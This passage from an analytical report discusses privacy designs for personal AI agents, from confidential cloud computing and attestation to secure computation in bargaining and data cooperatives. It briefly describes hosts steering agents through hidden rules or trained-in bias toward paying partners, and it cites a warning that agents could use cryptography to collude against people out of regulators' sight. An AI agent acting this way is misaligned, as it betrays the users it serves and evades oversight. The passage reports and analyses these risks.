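Apple introduced its version in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. The servers delete the data after answering, and administrators have no way to log in. An outside company relays the requests to hide where they come from, which makes it hard for someone who has broken into one server to steer a particular person's requests to it.

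Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, called Apple's design far better than many others. It notes that Apple can promise to keep no user data only if it doesn't train models on that data. A server that keeps no user data can't hold a lasting preference model, so the phone has to store the model and send the relevant parts with each request.

Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which has similar protections. Its early uses on Pixel phones included timely suggestions and summaries of recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that, like Apple's, discards data after each session.

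A personal agent needs a longer memory than that. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that protects users' data across their devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, reports that this was still a plan in September. If Google succeeds, this memory would come closer than any of these products to a lasting preference model that its own host can't read. Meta has promised encryption for Muse with the same aim.

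### What users still have to trust

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report several flaws. One might let an attacker use the timing of messages to identify who had sent a request, though they rated it hard to exploit. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still access the data if it chose to.

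The user's phone doesn't check the server's attestation itself. A central Google service checks it and approves the server, so Google could make that service approve altered software that copies the data out. Google also designs the chips that run the models. It has published digests of its software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later.

Apple's design makes a secret change harder, because its devices won't send data to software that isn't in the public log. But Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new entry, so experts may know that a new version is running before they can examine it. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. Users of either system have to trust its maker, though they can catch Apple breaking its word more easily than they can catch Google.

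Protected hardware can fail too. Researchers with physical access to servers have broken some kinds of it, and a host always has physical access to its own machines. Apple photographs the components of its servers before sealing them, to catch tampering. In June 2026 it began to extend its system to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips, and planned to phase in the full protections there over the summer. For components that could leak data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or careless manufacturer can't defeat the check alone.

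Cryptographic methods that let computers work on encrypted data could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. But Anderson and colleagues estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle. The methods suit smaller jobs, such as checking whether two limit prices overlap.

### Steering an agent without seeing its data

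As with the sealed agent that sold the hatchback for $440, hiding the data from the host doesn't make an agent loyal. Attestation doesn't change this, because the attested software may be programmed to favour an insurer that pays. In Google's system, a server inside the protected area filters the model's answers to enforce Google's policies and keep out copyrighted text. This is reasonable, but it shows that a host can change answers it can't read. A rule that moved a partner's insurance policy to the top of the list would work the same way.

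Bias that comes from training is harder to find than a rule written in the code. An expert who reads the code may spot a line that names an insurer. But if training has made the model favor that insurer, the bias is spread over billions of parameters, and the attestation is still valid. A more capable model doesn't help because, as Zhang and colleagues argue in their case for user-centric agents, greater capability only amplifies the objective the model was given.

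A model on the user's own device can have the same bias. But once someone has downloaded a model, its maker can't adjust it for that person, see what it recommends or easily learn whether the bias worked. The user can also ask another company's model the same question and compare the answers. A host that runs the agent can do everything the maker of a downloaded model can't, even on protected hardware, if it also controls updates and collects commission on each sale.

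### Open code, audits and separate suppliers

Publishing the code is the most direct remedy for hidden rules. Apple publishes the compiled software that its servers run. It has also released the source code of some key components under a limited licence, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, and its rewards for reporting flaws start at $50,000.

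Kapoor and colleagues go further and consider open-weight models essential. A small company that builds a loyal agent on a closed model depends on a supplier that may change its strategy. Open models carry risks too. Kapoor and colleagues expect the licences of Meta's and Google's models to forbid agents that draw revenue away from those companies' platforms, and Chinese models have to comply with the Chinese government's rules. Simply reading a model's weights also doesn't reveal a bias, though researchers who have the weights can test the model as often as they like.

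An independent audit helps only with the issues it covers. NCC Group examined how data might escape from Google's system, but its review left out the phone apps that use the system and the AMD platform beneath some of the servers. It also did not test whether the answers served users. Testers with many accounts could check this, as with the other loyalty tests.

Attestation could make such tests more reliable. In an ordinary cloud, a host could give inspectors a better-behaved agent than its customers get. If the digest covers the code, the model and its standing instructions, users can check that they have the same version that passed the test. The host would need to have each new version tested, which would slow its updates.

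Another remedy is to have one company supply the model and another keep the data. Apple's new Siri is the largest example. It uses a custom version of Google's Gemini, and Apple never stores the data, according to its software chief, Craig Federighi (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). Federighi and other Apple executives also told reporters that Siri uses neither the Gemini app nor the systems that serve Google's own customers (MacTechNews, *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*). Google helped build the model, but if the design works, it doesn't see what people ask Siri. Apple controls the software.

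Such a split makes tailored steering harder, because the company that shapes what the model favors doesn't learn about individual users. It works best when the two companies have no other business together. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, so the two have many reasons to please each other. The split also doesn't restrain Apple, which could still add its own rule for steering users.

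### Lost keys, thieves and governments

A host that can't read the data usually can't recover it. Someone who forgets an ordinary password gets a reset link, but if only the user has the key to an encrypted preference model, losing the key means losing the model. Apple's strongest encryption for online backups has this drawback, so Apple requires users to name a recovery contact or save a recovery key before they switch it on. People often handle keys badly. Around the end of 2020, the analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that about a fifth of all existing bitcoin was in lost or stranded wallets. A lost preference model is easier to replace than lost bitcoin, because a new agent can rebuild it from the same mailbox.

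Users can reduce the risk of losing the key by splitting it into three parts, any two of which restore it. A user might keep one part on their phone, give one to their sister and leave one with a bank. If they lose the phone, the other two parts still restore the key, but this also means the sister and the bank could together read the model.

Running an agent at home also makes its user responsible for security, and most people install updates less reliably than a cloud company does. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that running errands across apps requires deep access to data that Apple had walled off for years. An attacker who takes over such an agent may get the user's mailbox, payment details and preference model together.

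Storing preference models with a central host may be safer for each user but riskier for users as a group. Suppose that one home computer in 100 is broken into each year, while a host has a 1 in 200 chance of having everyone's data stolen. An individual user's data is then half as likely to be stolen if the host keeps it. But home computers have no central point of attack, whereas a breach of the host would expose millions of people at once, and a thief could use that many models to exploit a whole market.

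Authorities can still demand data from users. But a warrant to search a home covers one household, which will usually know about it, whereas a host can search millions of readable records without telling anyone. Governments can also pressure companies to change their designs. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new users in Britain, after the government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Encryption that only the user can undo therefore protects people from legal demands only while companies are legally allowed to offer it.

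The table compares the designs on the assumption that each works as its makers describe.

| Design | Host's curiosity | Host's steering | Legal demand | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | Only law and policy limit it | Easy, and the host can tailor it to each user | The host can hand over everything | One break-in can expose millions of users |
| Data store with extracts | The agent's host sees the extracts; the store's provider may see everything | Possible, with less information to tailor it | The host and the store's provider can each hand over what they can read | The store is a central target unless users encrypt it or run it themselves |
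| Own device, local model | No host sees the model | Possible through training or software updates | Authorities must go to the user | One user at a time, often with weaker defences |
| Own device, disguised prompts to a provider | Reduced, but a long history may undo the disguise | Possible through the provider's answers | The provider can hand over the disguised prompts | Thieves can attack the device or the provider's records |
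| Confidential computing | Prevented if the hardware and its maker deserve trust | Possible without seeing the data | Little to hand over unless the law forces a change of design | Hard from outside, but physical attacks have broken some hardware |

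## Bargaining without handing over the model

Suppose the hatchback's buyer and seller each run an agent at home, so that no host can read the $1,000 or the $400. The agents must still find out whether a deal is possible and agree on a price. If they haggle, their offers may reveal the limits. If they send the limits to a mediator, as in the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, the mediator can read both. Cryptographic methods can do some of a mediator's arithmetic without revealing the numbers to anyone.

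### Computing a price from hidden numbers

*Secure computation* is cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A simple version uses three servers run by different organisations. The buyer's agent splits $1,000 into three numbers that add up to it, such as 317, −2,140 and 2,823, and sends one to each server. The seller's agent splits $400 into 5,002, −1,310 and −3,292 and does the same. Each server adds its two numbers and publishes the sum. The three sums, 5,319, −3,450 and −469, add up to 1,400, and half of that is the midpoint, $700.

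If the agents pick the pieces at random from a large enough range, no server can learn anything useful from its own pieces. The servers could read the limits only by pooling their pieces. Checking that the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's takes more steps, but the principle is similar, and some methods let two agents do the whole check without servers.

However, each side can work out the other's limit from the price. A buyer who entered $1,000 and sees a price of $700 can double the price, subtract $1,000 and get the seller's limit of $400. The usual threat models for secure computation ignore such leaks, according to *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022), which examines them for average salaries. Two people who learn the average of their salaries can each work out what the other earns, but an average of 500 salaries reveals very little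 about anyone.

The midpoint rule also rewards lying. If the seller is honest, a buyer who enters $500 rather than the true limit of $1,000 pays $450 instead of $700. If both sides shade their entries as Chatterjee and Samuelson's theory predicts, the price is $633, but their limits can still be inferred. A buyer who knows the theory can work back from $633 to the seller's entry of $517, and from there to the seller's limit of $400.

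Revealing only whether a deal is possible is safer, unless someone can keep asking. A dealer posing as a series of buyers could enter $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten attempts would find a seller's limit between $0 and $1,000 to within about $1. A marketplace could allow each buyer only one attempt per car, but it would then have to know who the buyers are.

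### A price that neither side can influence

People have no reason to lie about their limits if what they say doesn't affect the price. Suppose a program picks a price uniformly at random between $0 and $1,500, and each agent accepts or refuses it. If the buyer would pay at most $1,000, the buyer's agent should accept any price up to that amount. Refusing $800 wouldn't lower the price, and could only lose the buyer a $200 gain. If the price is $650 and both agents accept, the buyer learns that the seller's minimum is no more than $650, but not the exact figure.

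However, many good deals fail. The price lands between $400 and $1,000 only 40% of the time, so the two gain $240 between them on average instead of $600. Drawing again after a failure would save some deals but bring back the reason to lie, because a buyer who expects another draw can refuse $900 and hope for $500.

A sensible fixed price does better. The table uses the earlier example, in which each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1,000. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, a pair would gain $167 on average.

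| How the price is set | Does honesty pay? | What a successful buyer can learn about the seller's limit | Average gain per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two entries | No | The exact limit, by working backwards | $141 |
| Fixed at $500 | Yes | It is $500 or less | $125 |
| Random, from $0 to $1,500 | Yes | It is no higher than the price drawn | $56 |
| Midpoint chosen by a host that reads both limits | Nobody has to report a limit | The exact limit | $167 |

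In this market, moving from the midpoint rule to a fixed price costs the average pair $16 and gives them much more privacy. The gains may be split unevenly, though. At a fixed price of $500, the hatchback's buyer gains $500 and the seller gains $100.

Cleverer rules don't avoid this. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) describes a result by Hagerty and Rogerson about rules that make honesty each side's best policy whatever the other side does. If all the money the buyer pays goes to the seller, essentially every such rule amounts to offering both sides a price, which may be random.

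How much a fixed price loses depends on the market. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, proved that the best fixed price always preserves at least 73.8% of welfare, meaning the value of the item to whoever ends up with it. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because welfare includes the value of an unsold car to its owner. If the hatchback's sale falls through, 40% of the achievable welfare remains, even though nobody has gained anything.

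No single share of the gains from trade is guaranteed in every case. The best fixed price captures at least 54% of the possible gains when they are on average as large as the item's value to the seller, but the guarantee falls to 26% when they are only a hundredth as large. These are worst cases; in the table's example, the fixed price captures 75%.

A bargaining rule can secure more of the gains from trade if honesty only has to be the best policy on average, when the other side is also honest. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best such rule always secures at least half of the gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite had shown that such a rule can't generally secure all of them.

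Choosing a good price or rule requires some knowledge of what people in the market will pay. A host with millions of preference models would have that knowledge, but for used cars a public price guide may be good enough. With a posted price, nobody has to collect individual limits, so the host loses its central view and no other party gains one, but some deals won't happen.

### The Danish sugar beet auction

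Privacy, honesty and efficiency conflict less in a market with many traders. In January 2008, Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in a double auction, where many buyers and sellers bid at once. *Secure MPC goes live* explains that each bid was encrypted before it left the bidder's computer. Three computers then found the market price from about 2,400 bids without decrypting them, according to CBS's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008). The computers revealed only the price and the list of buyers and sellers.

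The organisers chose this method because no single auctioneer was acceptable. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* reports that bids reveal a farmer's economic position and productivity, so farmers were reluctant to show them to Danisco, the sugar company. The contracts could also serve as security for farmers' debts to Danisco, which ruled out the growers' association as sole auctioneer. An outside consultancy would have been very expensive. Danisco, the association and the SIMAP research project therefore each took a third of the auctioneer's role.

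A price based on 2,400 bids reveals very little about any one farmer. One bid also barely changes the price, so a farmer has little to gain from lying. Partisia, which sells this technology, reports in *World's first commercial use of multi party computation* that the auction ran every year until 2015. It also cites a survey in which 78% of the farmers said confidential bids were important.

No single party could read the bids in the auction as long as the three organisations did not combine their pieces of the data. Danisco and the growers had opposing interests, which made collusion unlikely. Three servers run by subsidiaries of one platform company would offer much less protection.

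The trading rule also affects how much an auctioneer has to learn. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) considers an auctioneer who asks one person at a time yes-or-no questions and wants to learn only what determines the outcome. The auctioneer can do this when the highest bidder pays their own bid, but not when they pay the runner-up's bid. If the auctioneer can also ask how many people would pay at least, say, $500, it can be done under the runner-up rule and in some double auctions too. Secure computation could supply those counts without revealing who said yes.

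Used cars and noise disputes are harder cases than beet contracts, because every car is different and neighbours may bargain over several issues at once. A study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) ran such multi-issue negotiations among more than two agents entirely under secure computation. With many agents, most of the computing time went to generating random numbers and updating lists, and very little to evaluating offers.

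ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has set aside nearly £50 million for tools that would let agents deal with one another without going through a platform that can see everything. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) acknowledges that the cryptography involved is "not practical yet for many applications". It also warns that agents could use it to collude against people. If they did, a regulator might be unable to read the evidence.

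### Goethe's lawyer

The German poet Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret price and asked the publisher to make an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the secret price, the publisher would get the poem for the secret price. This gave the publisher no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer told him the secret price, so he could offer exactly that amount.

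Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) tell this story in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* and show how a seller could now do without the lawyer. The seller's first step is to lock in a price, say $650, which is 1010001010 in binary. Two large numbers, *g* and *h*, are public. For each binary digit, the seller picks a new secret number *r* and computes *g*^*r* if the digit is 0 or *h*^*r* if it is 1. The seller then divides the result by a huge prime and sends only the remainder.

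Both kinds of result look random, so the buyer can't read the price. The seller can't change it either, because passing off a 0 as a 1 would require solving a problem thought to be far beyond any computer today. The buyer then states a limit of $1,000. If the locked price is no higher, the seller reveals it. Otherwise the seller shows that the price is above the limit with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else about it. A smartwatch can do these calculations.

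The buyer knows that the seller didn't raise the price after hearing the $1,000 limit, but the seller now knows that limit and could use it the next time they meet. Canetti and colleagues point out that methods that also hide the buyer's side give people more ways to cheat. For instance, whoever sees the result first might break off before the other side sees it.

Zero-knowledge proofs are simpler to use for single facts. A buyer's agent could prove that an account holds at least $900 without revealing the balance. The bank would have to sign the balance first, because otherwise the agent could prove the claim about an invented number. No institution can certify the most a buyer would pay, so a proof can show that the buyer has enough money but not that their offer is their limit.

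### A negotiator on the user's device

*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) combines several of these tools in a design for agents that bargain from their users' devices. Two agents first use secure computation to check whether their price ranges overlap, and stop if the ranges don't. Each offer then comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it lies within the range the user authorised, and protected hardware shows that both agents run certified code. Once their offers nearly meet, the agents settle on the midpoint.

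The researchers trained a small language model to imitate one 14 times its size. They report that on the best of three grades of device, the overlap check took 120 milliseconds and each proof took 80.

However, the bargaining took place only in controlled scenarios based on public data about medical costs and business shipments, with no real insurer or customer. In the comparison of whole systems, the paper's system reached an acceptable deal in 87% of trials, against 76% for a version run entirely in the cloud and 71% for one run entirely on the device. In a separate study, 45 people rated the system out of 5. When they could see a record of the agent's decisions, their ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.1 for trust and from 2.1 to 4.3 for how easy the decisions were to understand.

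The best results came from a system that runs a small model on the device and sends complex negotiations to the cloud when that model's confidence is low. Roy and Singh's rules keep financial data on the device, but a complicated insurance claim may be hard to describe without revealing something just as private.

Their privacy score alone doesn't show that a limit stayed secret. They report that the system exposes 14 bits of information, compared with 256 for the cloud version, but 14 bits are enough to write down any whole-dollar limit up to $16,383. The score also leaves out anything the agent's behaviour reveals, a problem they leave for later work.

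The overlap check can also be abused. If the hatchback's buyer enters a maximum of $450 and the check finds an overlap, the buyer knows they never have to offer more. The proofs don't prevent this, because they show only that an offer fits the range the agent entered.

### Adding noise to the offers

Rani proposes a defence against counterparties who read a limit from the pattern of offers. The agent adds a random amount to each offer or subtracts one from it. The typical size of this noise in round *t* is

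noise in round *t* = starting noise × (1 − *t*/*T*)^β

where *T* is the last possible round and β sets how fast the noise fades. Early offers get the most noise, and later ones get less so that it doesn't spoil a deal that is close.

In Rani's simulations, the noise cut the three prediction programs' success rate from over 80% to between 32% and 40%. Negotiations succeeded less often (90.4%, down from 97.0%) and took about 43% longer.

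These programs had trained only on offers without noise, which put them at a disadvantage. Rani also tested one that adapted to the noise, and it was right 34.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% for a similar program that hadn't adapted. The small gain is reassuring, but Rani tested only one program that adapted, and it did worse than two of those that hadn't. A counterparty with thousands of noisy negotiations to learn from might do much better.

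A more serious weakness is that when noise pushes an offer above the buyer's limit, the agent cuts it back to exactly the limit. By the last round, the formula's offer has reached the limit, so the noise pushes it too high about half the time, and the agent then offers the limit itself. A counterparty who sees several offers stop at the same figure can guess that it is the buyer's limit.

Rani's proof of privacy assumes that the agent instead caps offers at a public ceiling, such as $8,000 for every customer, but the experiments didn't use one. A public ceiling would hide the user's limit better, but noise could then push an offer above that limit. Alice, whose budget is $3,000, could end up with a premium of $3,200.

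The fading noise also weakens the privacy guarantee. Differential privacy measures the privacy loss in each round by a number, ε. Apart from a small allowance for rare events, no offer can be more than e^ε times as likely under one limit as under another close to it. An ε of 1 allows a ratio of about 2.7. In Rani's scheme, ε is inversely proportional to the noise, so it becomes infinite in the last round, when the noise reaches zero. Rani therefore keeps a minimum noise of 0.05 in the experiments, which with the other settings gives that round an ε of 20. This allows a ratio of about 485 million, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection in that round. Rani accepts that the total privacy loss over all rounds may be large and relies on the measured fall in successful guesses.

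The scheme also seems to cost buyers money, although Rani reports a slight improvement in results. Rani bases this claim on the final price divided by the agent's limit, which rose from 0.890 to 0.908, but a higher ratio means a buyer pays more. At those ratios, Alice would pay $2,724 instead of $2,670, and with the strongest noise tested she would pay $2,862.

An agent can add noise with almost no computation and without the other side's cooperation. But this protects only against counterparties and others who see the offers. A host that runs the agent in readable form still sees the $3,000.

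### Hiding among other shoppers

Alavi and Nozari suggest three remedies for agents that reveal their users' budgets by the way they shop. They haven't built or tested any of them, though their headphone experiment gives some idea of how well each would work.

An anonymising intermediary would turn a personal description into a generic request before the shopping agent sees it. "A graduate student who needs headphones for the bus and the library" might become "durable wireless headphones with noise cancellation". The rewriting would have to be thorough, because agents still revealed most of the difference between budgets when their profiles did not mention money. Agents given only a secret budget figure revealed far less. An intermediary that passes on only a list of features and a maximum price might help a lot, provided the agent does not disclose the maximum.

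Making shoppers look alike doesn't benefit all of them. When agents had only a secret figure, the program that read the transcripts guessed too low for the richest shoppers and too high for the poorest. A seller who used those estimates to set prices would undercharge the rich and might lose the poor as customers.

The intermediary reads the full description, so if it is a company that serves millions of people, central visibility has only moved to that company. A program on the user's own device avoids this, as PromptPET does when it disguises requests to a chatbot.

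In profile rotation, the agent presents a different character each time it shops, perhaps a student on Monday and a consultant on Thursday. Characters picked at random reveal nothing about the user's budget, but they make the agent worse at its job, since a user who is a student gains little from an agent that asks about audiophile features. A seller can still link the visits by recognising the delivery address or bank card. Rotation needs no new central party because the user's device could choose the characters, but a host that chose them would still know the real person behind each one.

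Under federated aggregation, agents would shop through a shared pool, and no seller could link a conversation to a particular buyer. This would stop a shop from building a file on a buyer over the years. It would do much less to protect the buyer within the current conversation. In the headphone experiment, the conversation revealed the budget even without personal details. The pool's operator could also become a new centre, because something has to send each answer back to the right buyer.

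### Bargaining as a group

Buyers could also use their combined data to bargain together, through a data cooperative that its members own. In the earlier example, six buyers, two each with limits of $100, $200 and $300, face a seller with no costs. At the seller's best single price, $200, the seller earns $800 and the buyers gain $200 in total. A cooperative could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $810 for all six items, then charge members $90, $145 or $170, depending on their limits. All six buyers would be better off than at the single price, gaining $390 in total, and the seller would earn $10 more.

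The cooperative needs to know everyone's limit to set those charges, which gives it central visibility, although over far fewer people than a large host has. Its members also have a reason to lie, because a $300 buyer who claims a limit of $100 pays $80 less. Secure computation could calculate the charges without showing anyone the limits, but it couldn't stop members from lying about them. The plan can also collapse if the seller lures away the two richest members with a slightly better offer, so they would have to commit in advance.

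A cooperative has a clearer advantage when it sells data or refuses to. In the example by Acemoglu and colleagues, two similar people sell their data for almost nothing. The data is worth 2 to the platform, but the privacy they lose is worth 5.5 to them in total. If they could only sell together, they would demand at least 5.5, the platform would refuse, and both would keep their privacy. Selling jointly protects them without anyone reading their data, but only if most people who resemble them join too.

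Members of a cooperative can vote out its managers, which users of a commercial host can't do. That makes the managers more accountable, but it doesn't protect the files from thieves or court orders. Being on the members' side also doesn't necessarily mean a cooperative should see their secrets. The Danish growers' own association, for example, held only one of the three servers.
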